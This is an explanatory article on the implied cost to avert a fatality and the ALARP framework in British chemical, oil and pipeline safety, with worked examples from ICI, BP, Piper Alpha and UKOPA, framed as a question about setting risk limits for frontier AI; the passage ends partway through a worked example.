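# Implied cost to avert a fatality as a limit on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

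## How expected deaths are turned into a sum of money

The implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF) is the cost of a safety measure divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. Safety engineers in industries such as chemicals, oil and shipping use it to decide whether another valve or lifeboat is worth buying. They compare the ICAF with the sum that society seems willing to pay to prevent one death. They should buy the measure if its ICAF is below that sum, and can usually leave it out if its ICAF is a thousand times higher.

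An operator can use the implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF) to judge whether a particular safety measure is worth its cost. The industries that use ICAF apply a different limit to decide whether an activity may go on at all. The question for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is whether a company or regulator could also use a price per death averted to decide when a deployment is too dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems as risks that such models could pose. Any of these might kill a great many people.

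### From a hazard to expected deaths

A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm, such as a tank of chlorine. Risk is the chance that the harm reaches somebody. This distinction comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes decisions. Exposure turns a hazard into a risk. It covers who could be harmed, how many they are and how often they are within reach, so the same tank is a much smaller risk in a desert than beside a housing estate.

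A hypothetical chemical plant could have two kinds of accident. Engineers expect a small leak that kills one worker once in 100 years, and a large release that kills 200 people in the houses next door once in 20,000 years. Each accident's expected deaths per year are its frequency multiplied by the number of people it kills, which gives 1/100 × 1 = 0.01 for the leak and 1/20,000 × 200 = 0.01 for the release. The plant's total is 0.02 expected deaths per year, or one death every fifty years on average. Industry documents call this yearly total "potential loss of life" or "expectation value".

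Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills one particular person. To calculate it, Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, take the risk to an imaginary person who never leaves the spot and multiply it by the share of time that a real person spends there. A neighbour of the invented plant would run a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year if they never left home, and 1 in 40,000 if they were at home half the time.

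Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once, and it can be high even when every individual risk is low. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. The expected number of deaths is one a year, whether one person dies each year or a thousand die together once in a thousand years. To show the difference, analysts draw an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The curve for the invented plant starts just above 1 in 100 at N = 1, which counts both accidents. It drops to 1 in 20,000 at N = 2 and stays there up to N = 200.

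Adding up expected deaths gives the leak and the release equal weight, which isn't obviously right, since a disaster that kills 200 people seems to cause more alarm than 200 separate deaths. But Spouge and Skjong cite surveys in which the public did not want extra weight on rare, large accidents once the questions had removed other factors, such as blame and lack of control. HSE also preferred plain expected deaths to a formula that penalises large accidents in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn. This gives some support to the simple sum, though the evidence comes from accidents of the size that occur on railways and at chemical works.

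### The cost of a measure and the value of a prevented death

The formula for ICAF is a single division:

ICAF = annualised cost of the measure ÷ (expected deaths per year before the measure − expected deaths per year after it)

UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for Britain's onshore pipeline operators, gives the same formula under the name "cost of preventing a fatality". It annualises a cost by spreading the purchase price over the equipment's service life and adding the yearly running costs. HSE's more careful version discounts later costs and benefits, so a pound spent now counts for more than a pound spent in ten years. It also subtracts savings, such as the repair bills avoided when a valve prevents an explosion.

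Suppose the invented plant can fit automatic shut-off valves for £800,000. They last 20 years and cost £10,000 a year to maintain, so the annualised cost is £40,000 + £10,000 = £50,000. The valves would halve the frequency of both accidents, reducing expected deaths from 0.02 to 0.01 a year. ICAF is then £50,000 ÷ 0.01, or £5 million per death averted. This is a rate, not the amount the plant spends. Over 20 years the valves would cost £1 million and prevent 0.2 deaths on average, though quite possibly they would prevent none.

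Whether £5 million is a lot depends on the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the sum a society would pay to prevent one unidentified death. American agencies call it the value of a statistical life. It is usually estimated from people's willingness to pay to reduce a risk. If 100,000 people each run an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death this year, one death is expected among them. If each would pay £25 to remove the risk, together they would pay £2.5 million to prevent that expected death, so the VPF is £2.5 million. This is close to the figure that British pipeline operators now use. In 2001, HSE explained its own VPF of £1 million in the same way, with each person paying £10.

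Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026), a safety charity, defines the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) as the value people place on small reductions in fatality risk across a population, not the value of an identified person's life. Someone who would pay £25 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death implies a VPF of £2.5 million, but has not agreed to die for that sum. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff questions whether willingness to pay is consistent with reading VPF as the summed value of many small reductions in risk. His question is fair, because the British figure is based on what people said they would pay in hypothetical situations.

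The proportion factor is ICAF divided by VPF. For the valves it is £5 million ÷ £2.5 million = 2, so the plant would pay twice what the expected benefit is worth. An ordinary investor would not buy the valves at that ratio, but British safety law lets an operator refuse a measure only when the ratio is grossly above 1.

Some writers use ICAF and VPF interchangeably. The Irish energy regulator nearly does this. In its method, which UKOPA describes, the analyst compares a "calculated ICAF" with a "defined ICAF", which serves as a VPF. Spouge and Skjong treat the cost of averting a fatality as a property of a specific measure, while VPF is the yardstick for judging that measure. Confusing the two is a bad mistake because a high ICAF is a reason to reject a measure, while a high VPF is a reason to accept it. A reader who meets an unexplained "ICAF of £5 million" can't tell whether that is what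 the valves cost per death averted or what society is willing to pay to avert one. From here on, ICAF means the calculated cost and VPF means the yardstick.

### Gross disproportion and the three bands

The bias towards safety goes back to a death in a British coal mine. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a section of underground roadway collapsed onto a Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued, and the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

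The Court of Appeal interpreted those two words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it on the other. The mine owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner therefore bears the burden of proof. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE still bases its test on it. The courts have never given authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate, so the numerical ratios in use today come from regulators and industry bodies.

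HSE applies the *Edwards* test within a scheme that sorts risks into three bands. The figures below are the boundaries for a member of the public. For workers, the upper boundary is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year.

| Band | Individual risk of death per year | What the operator must do | Use of ICAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons | None |
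| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Adopt every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Helps to show which measures the operator may refuse |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep to good practice and take any cheap, obvious step | Seldom needed |

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk is ALARP once every further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. HSE adds that not everyone has to agree to take the risk. Even in the middle band, ICAF alone can't establish that a risk is ALARP, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument, or as an excuse for falling below established good practice.

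A second version of the invented plant shows why ICAF can't set the upper boundary. Suppose the large release would happen once in 1,000 years instead of once in 20,000, so that expected deaths are 0.21 a year. The same valves halve that figure, so their ICAF falls to about £480,000 and the plant should obviously fit them. But the release would still happen once in 2,000 years, and a neighbour who never left home would run five times the permitted risk. The only further measure is a sealed building around the tanks, which costs £18 million a year. It cuts the frequency to once in 20,000 years and prevents 0.09 deaths a year. Its ICAF is therefore £200 million, or 80 times the VPF.

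The boundary requires the operator to put up the building, reduce the risk some other way, or close the plant, even though the operator could carry on without the building if cost were the only test. Under HSE's guidance for chemical sites, operators in the intolerable band had to act almost regardless of cost, and cost-benefit analysis did not apply.

The two tests rest on different moral ideas. HSE calls the first equity, the principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The second is utility, which compares costs with benefits, and HSE says that utility-based criteria set no upper bound on risk. Spouge and Skjong, writing from an engineering perspective, likewise describe cost-benefit criteria as "not strictly risk criteria at all", because these criteria evaluate the need to reduce a risk but not the significance of the risk itself.

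HSE's upper limit for large accidents comes from a political judgement about one place, not from a price. HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their risks, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to the sites to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and calls its boundaries guidelines to be read with common sense. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework.

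In writing on AI, a risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, which Koessler and colleagues note is also called a "tolerability limit". A capability threshold is a limit stated as what an AI model is able to do. A risk threshold for frontier AI would thus set the upper boundary, which ICAF doesn't do in industry. But Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a risk threshold must decide how far to take the cost of mitigation into account, and a price per death averted could inform that choice.

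### What the calculation needs

The figures for the invented plant were all assumed. A real analyst has to find them, and the division is meaningful only if five requirements are met.

1. A known source of harm. The analyst must be able to point to a tank, a ship or a stretch of pipe. Even a pipeline needs some care here, because its societal risk depends on how many kilometres the analyst includes.

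2. Accident frequencies. The best ones come from records of past failures. HSE admits that others are no more than "a complex set of expert judgements", with large margins of error.

3. A counted population. Somebody has to know how many people are within reach of each accident, and for how much of the time.

4. A measure with a known effect. ICAF divides by the difference between two risk estimates, so an error in either passes straight into the answer. If the valves at the first plant cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a half, their ICAF rises from £5 million to £50 million.

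5. Someone who pays. *Edwards* puts the computation on the owner of the mine, and HSE holds employers to account only for risks they can control. A railway need not ask whether dearer tickets will push passengers into more dangerous cars. Nor may a company plead poverty, because HSE excludes the ability to afford a measure from the assessment of its cost.

Industry has rules for when some of this information is missing. If the gaps are modest, HSE expects the analyst to vary the doubtful figures and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the likelihood of an accident is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. If nobody can estimate a measure's benefit well enough to judge whether it is reasonably practicable, UKOPA's guide applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty does not justify doing nothing. The operator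 may then still have to act, but without a usable ICAF to show how much is enough.

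## How chemical and oil companies first put a price on a life saved

By the early 1970s, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company, was dividing the cost of safety equipment by the number of deaths it would prevent. Its plants had grown during the 1960s and ran at higher temperatures and pressures. Gibson explained in *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* (1977) that the traditional approach of learning from each accident and writing a rule to prevent the next was no longer enough, because a single accident at a modern plant could be enormous. One or two dangerous incidents had already alarmed the company.

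ICI's engineers looked for hazards while a plant was still being designed, and at first used their own judgement to decide which ones to remove. They later calculated how much the company had spent per death averted. In *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes* (1974), Bulloch reported that the amounts ranged from tens of thousands of pounds to hundreds of millions, a roughly ten-thousandfold range. ICI might also have rejected inexpensive measures that a calculation would have supported. The company wanted a set figure per death averted so that it could spend its safety money consistently.

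### The fatal accident rate

ICI first needed to measure the risk itself, and it used the fatal accident rate, which is the number of deaths in 100 million hours of exposure. Gibson illustrates the rate with 1,000 people who each work 2,500 hours a year for 40 years, or 100 million hours in total. A rate of 4 means that four of them will die in accidents at work.

The British chemical industry had a rate of 3.5, compared with 40 for coal mining and 67 for construction. Staying at home scored 3, travelling by car 57 and rock climbing 4,000. Because the rate is based only on hours of exposure, a dangerous activity doesn't look safe just because people spend little time on it.

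For new plants, ICI decided that no employee should face a higher risk than the company's average over its safest ten consecutive years. About half of its past deaths came from causes such as falls and road accidents, which the design of a chemical process could hardly affect. ICI therefore set the target for process risks, such as explosions and gassings, at half that average. Gibson put this target at a fatal accident rate of 2 for all process risks together. If the engineers were not sure they had found every process risk, each one had to stay below 0.4. The 0.4 limit came from Trevor Kletz, an ICI safety engineer, who had proposed in 1971 that no single risk should contribute more than about a tenth of the industry's rate of 3.5.

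A rate of 2 gives someone who works 2,500 hours a year a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each year, a twentieth of the limit that HSE later set for workers. Gibson admitted the choice of 2 was subjective, but defended it on moral grounds and said cost was not a factor.

### One detonation, step by step

Bulloch shows the method on a hypothetical plant that mixes chlorine with another gas. Too much chlorine can make the mixture detonate, and a shutdown system is supposed to stop the process before that happens.

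1. Faults such as a control valve that fails open push the chlorine ratio too high about 1.41 times a year.

2. The shutdown system itself breaks 1.2 times a year. Staff test it monthly, so each fault lasts half a month on average before anyone finds it. The system is therefore out of action for 1.2 × 1/24 = 0.05 of the time.

3. A detonation needs both failures at once. Its frequency is 1.41 × 0.05, or about 0.071 a year, which is once in 14 years.

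4. Four operators take turns to run the plant alone. Each is on shift for a quarter of the plant's running time, spends a sixth of the shift near the reactor, and has a 1 in 20 chance of dying if caught in a detonation. One operator's yearly risk is 0.071 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/20, or about 1 in 6,800.

5. Each operator works 2,200 hours a year, which turns that risk into a fatal accident rate of about 6.8.

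This rate was more than three times the target, even before counting the plant's other dangers. A better shutdown system, costing an extra £2,000, would reduce detonations to one in 210 years and the rate to 0.45. With the remaining process risks added, the operator's total was below the target.

Bulloch considered the cost only after that. The £2,000 modification would cost about £500 a year, counting maintenance, depreciation and the return on capital. The four operators worked a total of 8,800 hours a year, and the new system would cut their fatality rate by 6.35 deaths per 100 million hours, preventing 0.00056 deaths a year. Dividing £500 by 0.00056 gives about £900,000 per death averted. The modification passed because this was below ICI's "secondary criterion" of £1 million.

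Bulloch called the £900,000 an "implied value of a life", though it is an implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF). The £1 million served as a value of preventing a fatality (VPF), but it was not based on a survey. ICI's engineers chose it because most of their safety money would do more good if spent on measures that cost less than £1 million per life saved.

ICI used the price mainly for risks above its target, whereas HSE's later scheme uses it for risks below a fixed upper limit. If a plant met ICI's target, the engineers could stop reducing risk. If it couldn't, the divisional board decided whether to tolerate the extra risk, and the £1 million was a guide to how much to spend on reducing it. ICI expected such cases among its own railway shunters and miners, whose trades had fatal accident rates of 45 and 40. Because the board could approve exceptions, the target was a goal rather than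 a tolerability limit in HSE's sense.

### Adding the accident to the yearly accounts

Gibson had a fuller method for these exceptions. The analyst prices all the consequences of an accident, including the deaths, the damage, the lost production and the reaction of the public and officials. Multiplying the total by the accident's frequency gives a yearly cost. For each possible safety measure, the analyst then adds the measure's yearly cost to the yearly accident cost that would remain, and picks the option with the lowest total. The options must always include closing the plant or never building it.

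Gibson needed to put a price on the deaths, and called it the "Socially Acceptable Premium" to take some of the emotion out of the subject. Road planners were using £39,300 per life at the time. Gibson thought £100,000 was defensible for the chemical industry, but expected critics to accuse the industry of raising profits at the expense of employees' lives. Gibson therefore suggested a range from £100,000 to £1 million.

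Bulloch's detonation shows how much depends on which figure the company picks from that range. The table counts only the cost of the deaths and of the extra protection.

| Yearly cost | Original shutdown system | Better shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra protection | £0 | £500 |
| Expected deaths, at £1 million each | £600 | £40 |
| Total at £1 million | £600 | £540 |
| Expected deaths, at £100,000 each | £60 | £4 |
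| Total at £100,000 | £60 | £504 |

The better system is narrowly worth its cost if a life saved is valued at £1 million, but far from worth it at £100,000. Gibson's method also counts damage, however. The better system prevents about 0.066 detonations a year, so it would pay for itself even with no value placed on life if each detonation cost more than about £7,500 in repairs and lost production.

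Gibson, like HSE later, gave no extra weight to accidents that kill many people, so long as the overall risk met the target. If the risk exceeded the target, Gibson counted the public's reaction as a cost. A small accident might lead to stricter inspections, while a disaster might lead the government to ban the activity.

Bulloch had doubts about applying this reasoning fully. Published estimates of the value of a life were then mostly several tens of thousands of pounds. If ICI spent money only where saving a life cost less than that, it would cut most of its budget for protecting the public and give the savings to hospitals for cancer screening. By the same logic, the fire service might be justified in letting more firefighters die, if their lives were worth so little. Bulloch concluded that "there is something inadequate about an argument which is wholly economic", and wanted to set an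 acceptable level of risk before considering the price.

### BP's bands and the valve that failed

The oil company BP later published cut-offs for the cost per death averted. Rushton (2006), in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, a set of slides by an HSE inspector, reproduces them as they stood in 1994, citing a paper by M. S. Hogh from that year and an earlier one by A. B. Fleishman and Hogh (1989). BP calculated the ICAF after subtracting expected losses from the annualised cost, and treated the answer as follows:

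- Below $1 million per life, the measure was worthwhile.
- Between $1 million and $10 million, BP considered other issues as well.
- Above $10 million, the measure was not worthwhile except in extraordinary circumstances.

Subsea isolation valves had an implied cost of £80 million per life saved. A riser is the pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and a platform. If it breaks below the platform's shutdown valve, that valve can't stop the contents of the pipeline from escaping, but a second valve on the seabed can. At the exchange rate of the early 1990s, £80 million was about $120 million, or twelve times BP's upper cut-off. Cox (1990), in *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations*, reports that Fleishman and Hogh had found precedents for valuing a life at between £200,000 and £3 million. Even at the highest of these values, the valves had a proportion factor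 of about 27.

On 6 July 1988, before Fleishman and Hogh's paper appeared, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a fire that ruptured the gas riser from a neighbouring platform. The gas caused a second explosion and fed the fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recalled thirty years later that the platform's managers had rejected subsea valves as impractical, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

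Operators fitted the valves after the disaster, though not on every pipeline. A minister told Parliament that six pipelines had such valves before Piper Alpha and that about 124 large, high-pressure pipelines still lacked them (Hansard, 1989). Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) counts ten earlier systems and another 57 fitted afterwards, at a cost of more than £250 million.

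The law did not require operators to fit subsea shutdown valves. The government made emergency shutdown valves compulsory on the platforms themselves in 1989, and a minister still hoped in 1990 to regulate subsea valves early the next year (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen recommended against an immediate requirement. Hansard's *Offshore installations* records that operators were instead to show in a safety case, a document required for each installation, that they had adequate protection against hazards from risers and pipelines. The conference paper *Subsea pipeline isolation systems* reports that Cullen also asked for studies of how to make the valves cheaper and more reliable, so that fitting them would more often be reasonably practicable.

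The official reason for most of the 57 systems was that operators had reassessed their platforms, at the request of the government's director of safety, and found that some needed a second line of defence. Oil & Gas Journal mentions large gas pipelines in particular. Its article *North Sea ESV Program Is Focus of Summer Weather Window* reports that Occidental, which had operated Piper Alpha, began its programme within three months of the explosion, before the first official guidelines.

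The £80 million figure may have been wrong, or the industry may have overruled it. If it had held for all 57 systems, £250 million would have prevented about three deaths. To meet BP's $10 million cut-off, the systems would have had to prevent about 38, leaving running costs aside. That is less than a quarter of the Piper Alpha toll, so a one-in-four chance of averting another disaster of that size would have justified the money. Before 1988 an analyst could easily have thought such a chance far too high, but afterwards it was much harder to dismiss. The ICAF of a valve also varies a great deal between a small oil line and a large gas line beside a crowded platform, so a single figure of £80 million couldn't show whether the systems were worth fitting across the whole North Sea.

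BP itself kept using the calculation. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992) says that BP gave the Cullen inquiry a paper on how it balanced cost and risk when considering these valves for existing platforms, and that it was turning the approach into a company guideline. Wendes, who worked on BP's response to the inquiry, put engineering judgement ahead of risk analysis and warned that people soon forget the assumptions behind impressive-looking risk figures.

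### When the safety measure kills people

Installing a subsea valve may involve divers and helicopters, which puts workers at risk. Cox therefore subtracts the deaths expected during the work from the deaths that the measure should prevent, and notes that this may rule out some otherwise attractive upgrades.

Kletz made this a general objection to judging one risk at a time. *Looking Beyond ALARP* (Kletz, 2004) describes an American proposal to cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Opponents argued that building the equipment would kill more people than the cleaner air would save. Kletz gives no figures and calls this an allegation, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that it occurred.

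ICI's accident rates show when the objection matters. Over 20 years, Bulloch's better shutdown system would prevent about 0.011 deaths. At the construction industry's rate of 67 deaths per 100 million hours worked, about 17,000 hours of building work would cause as many. A £2,000 modification would need far less labour than that, but a large structure that removes a small risk might need that much.

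Kletz also did such a calculation for ICI, which was moving a chemical 200 miles by road in a weak solution. A concentrated form would cut the cost by 80 per cent, but it was corrosive and could injure someone if a tanker burst. Some colleagues wanted to keep the weak solution as a reasonably practicable precaution. Kletz calculated that the concentrate would prevent one death every twelve years in ordinary road accidents, and ICI switched to it. Counting only chemical spills would have favoured the weak solution, even though it was more dangerous overall.

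### Failure records, a fixed site and a list of staff

Bulloch could complete the detonation calculation because ICI knew how often valves failed, where the reactor stood and which four people worked beside it. The least certain figure was the 1 in 20 chance that a detonation would kill an operator who was present, which Bulloch called the best estimate available. If the true chance were 1 in 5, the ICAF would fall from £900,000 to about £225,000.

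An offshore platform also has a fixed position and a crew that the operator can count. BP's largest had about 200 people on board. Accident frequencies were harder to find because, as Cox points out, large accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from statistics alone. Cox reprints a 1983 analysis of Heimdal, a Norwegian platform, which estimated that a fire from a leaking riser would engulf the crew's shelter area once in 2,600 years. The confidence limits were once in 980 years and once in 11,000 years, so an ICAF that depended on this frequency would vary by the same factor of eleven.

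ICI found it harder to set a target for the public than for its staff. It had derived the staff target from its record of deaths, but so few members of the public died in industrial accidents that Gibson had no such record to use. Gibson suggested a fatal accident rate between 0.001 and 0.02, a twentyfold range, and asked the audience how to choose.

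## The test at British chemical sites and pipelines today

ICI and BP chose for themselves how much to pay per death averted. Today, the operator of a large British chemical works must also satisfy a regulator under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, which replaced the 1999 regulations. Operators must "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as a duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and operators of the most hazardous sites must show in a written safety report that they have done so. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 place a similar duty on operators of pipelines that could cause a major accident.

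Neither set of regulations contains a price per death or a formula. Those come from guidance, and HSE has withdrawn much of it.

### Which guidance still applies

*Reducing risks, protecting people*, the 2001 document that sets out the three bands, is now in the National Archives. HSE says it still relies on the framework and has not changed the principles, but that the framework is not guidance for operators.

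Inspectors had two internal circulars on how to apply the framework at major sites, the *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. HID stands for the Hazardous Installations Directorate. HSE's index of circulars, *Semi permanent circulars*, lists both as withdrawn. HSE has also archived its principles for cost-benefit analysis and the accompanying checklist, which were part of a wider set of staff guidance listed in its *Expert guidance on risk management*.

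| Document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| COMAH Regulations and Pipelines Safety Regulations | In force | Operators, by law |
| *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) | Archived, but HSE still relies on its framework | Nobody directly; it explains HSE's decisions |
| HSE's cost-benefit principles and checklist | Archived | Formerly a guide for inspectors |
| HSE's two circulars on ALARP at major sites | Withdrawn | Formerly a guide for inspectors |
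| UKOPA's pipeline guide (January 2026) | Current | Voluntary for pipeline operators |
| Irish energy regulator's ALARP guidance (December 2024) | Current | Mandatory in Ireland |

UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, still cites one of the withdrawn circulars and the archived principles as sources for the method in its 2026 guide.

### Good practice before any sum

The test starts with good practice, which means approved codes, recognised standards, HSE guidance and whatever competent companies in the industry normally do. HSE treated this as the minimum for every site. If good practice deals fully with a hazard, the operator does not need to weigh the risk against the cost, because the people who wrote the standard have already done so. But HSE warned that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public, so a site beside a housing estate may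 well have to go further.

The operator then answers two questions from HSE, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the first, the operator should list possible measures. Leaving aside shutting the plant, HSE expected this list to be empty in only a minority of cases. The operator uses the implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF) in answering the second question. If a measure looks reasonable to an engineer, the operator has to adopt it or show that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

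An operator who wants to avoid a safety measure has a reason to exaggerate its cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a copy of a draft that HSE wrote, lists the costs an inspector should accept. They include installation, training, maintenance and the production lost if the plant has to shut down solely to fit the equipment, but not the cost of a deluxe version of the measure. An oil company that halts production to work on a platform can pump the oil later, so it can claim only the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. If lost production strongly influences a decision to refuse a measure, the operator should also show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the decision.

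Some measures move a risk from one group to another. A site might replace a large storage tank with drums, which protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums. HSE subtracted the added risk from the benefit, but only to the extent that the operator controlled that risk.

### A rural pipeline, worked through

UKOPA gives a fictional example of a rural pipeline. The pipeline's F-N curve lies above the line that the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers uses to judge societal risk, so the operator has to consider further protection. One option is to lay concrete slabs over 300 metres of the pipe to shield it from diggers.

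1. Expected deaths. Added over every way in which this stretch of pipe could fail, the total is 0.000431 casualties a year, or one in about 2,300 years. Pipeline analysts generally count a life-changing injury as a casualty too, so the figure for deaths alone would be lower.

2. Cost. The slabs cost £1,250 a metre, or £375,000 in total. Spread over 40 years, this is £9,375 a year.

3. Effect. The slabs reduce expected casualties to 0.0000612 a year, so they prevent about 0.00037 a year.

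4. ICAF. Dividing £9,375 by 0.00037 gives about £25.4 million per death averted.

5. Proportion factor. UKOPA's value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure, originally a value for road schemes, raised in line with retail prices. Dividing £25.4 million by £2.5 million gives 10.1.

UKOPA recommends a limit of 10 for the proportion factor unless a company has already set its own. This makes the ceiling £25 million per death averted, and the slabs cost about 1 per cent more than that. UKOPA calls the result borderline and tells the operator to check that all the assumptions err on the side of safety. The operator may then decide to leave the slabs out.

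The other option is to replace the 300 metres with thick-walled pipe for £1 million. This would prevent slightly more casualties, about 0.0004 a year, at an ICAF of £62.3 million. The proportion factor is 24.9, and UKOPA rejects the measure as grossly disproportionate.

Neither answer is very secure. UKOPA divides the price of the slabs by 40 years without discounting. Under the HSE principles, an analyst discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of about 1.5 per cent a year. Since the operator pays for the slabs at the start and the benefits arrive over 40 years, discounting raises the slabs' proportion factor to between 13 and 14, and they are no longer borderline.

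The thick-walled pipe has the opposite problem, because it exceeds the limit of 10 by a factor of only 2.5. The draft checklist held by UKOPA warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure exceeds the limit by less than this uncertainty, the result isn't a compelling reason to refuse it, unless the analyst has already used the most cautious figures.

The ICAF also depends on the baseline. HSE wanted every option compared with the same starting point, which here is the unprotected pipe. On that basis the thick-walled pipe has an ICAF of £62 million, but the slabs would provide most of the same benefit. Choosing the thick-walled pipe instead of the slabs would cost another £15,625 a year and prevent another 0.0000316 casualties, or about £490 million for each extra death averted.

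In UKOPA's other example, 100 metres of the same slabs would prevent almost as many casualties on a suburban pipeline. Because there is less pipe to cover, the proportion factor falls to 3.4, so this operator can't refuse on grounds of cost.

Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities uses the same steps, with a VPF (its "defined ICAF") of at least €3.1 million. This figure is the Irish transport infrastructure agency's cost per fatality at 2011 prices, adjusted for inflation to 2022. To refuse a measure, an operator must show a ratio of at least 2 (€6.2 million per death averted), and it needs a robust justification if the ratio is below 10 (€31 million). An Irish operator with a robust justification could therefore refuse a measure with a ratio of 5, but UKOPA's recommended limit would require the measure.

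### How large a factor counts as gross

HSE has never set a formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and leaves it to be judged case by case. Its inspectors used rules of thumb, and the ones for nuclear sites come from evidence HSE gave in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

| Who uses it | Level of risk | Proportion factor needed to refuse a measure |
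|---|---|---|
| HSE's nuclear inspectors | Workers | Up to 3 |
| HSE's nuclear inspectors | Public, low risk | 2 |
| HSE's nuclear inspectors | Public, high risk | 10 |
| HSE's major-hazard inspectors (withdrawn) | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| HSE's major-hazard inspectors (withdrawn) | At the upper limit | At least 10 |
| UKOPA | Anywhere in the middle band | 10 |
| Irish regulator | Anywhere in the middle band | At least 2, with strong reasons needed below 10 |

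In one of the two withdrawn circulars, HSE wanted a factor of at least 10 at the upper limit, but in the other it described 10 as a suggested upper value and admitted that it was unclear how the factor should change with risk. Slides for a meeting of UKOPA (2006) say that the factor is rarely more than about 30. With today's VPF, a factor of 30 would mean a ceiling of £75 million per death averted, and the thick-walled pipe would pass.

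UKOPA's fixed factor of 10 is simpler than HSE's sliding scale, though UKOPA says the limit should rise with the risk. The fixed factor makes operators spend more than HSE's minimum when the risk is already low. When the risk is close to the upper limit, where HSE set 10 as a minimum, it may let them spend less than an inspector would want.

HSE also used the factor to allow for large accidents, which get no extra weight in the sum of expected deaths. It said it would give more weight to hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area. Inspectors could ask for a higher factor near a hospital or school, because patients and children are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable. HSE gave no figure for the increase, so an operator couldn't work out in advance how much more it would have to spend.

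Cost-benefit analysis does not apply when the risk is above the upper limit, so an operator can't use it to refuse a measure. HSE remarked that the duty to act above that limit implies a "very high, or infinite" factor.

An operator cannot usually use the same calculation to justify removing a safeguard. If the operator of the rural pipeline had laid the slabs years ago, it might now ask to remove them because they cost more than £25 million per death averted. HSE said it would allow an operator to relax a safeguard only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence showed a substance to be far less toxic than people had thought, or when far fewer people were at risk. It also would not accept a less protective option just because it was much cheaper, if the better one was reasonably practicable. Two identical pipelines could therefore both comply with the law, one with slabs and one without,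 depending on what their owners did in the past.

HSE's rule prevents a company from gradually trading away its safeguards because of uncertain estimates. But it also causes some inconsistency, which ICI had wanted to remove when it set a standard figure per death averted.

### What a rare explosion justifies

The draft checklist held by UKOPA also includes an example of a chemical plant with 25 years of life left. An explosion there would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the chance that it happens at all during the plant's life is about 1 in 4,000. The benefit of removing the danger completely is the value of all the casualties multiplied by that chance:

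- Deaths: 20 × £1,250,000 ÷ 4,000 = £6,250
- Serious injuries: 40 × £140,000 ÷ 4,000 = £1,400
- Slight injuries: 200 × £11,000 ÷ 4,000 = £550

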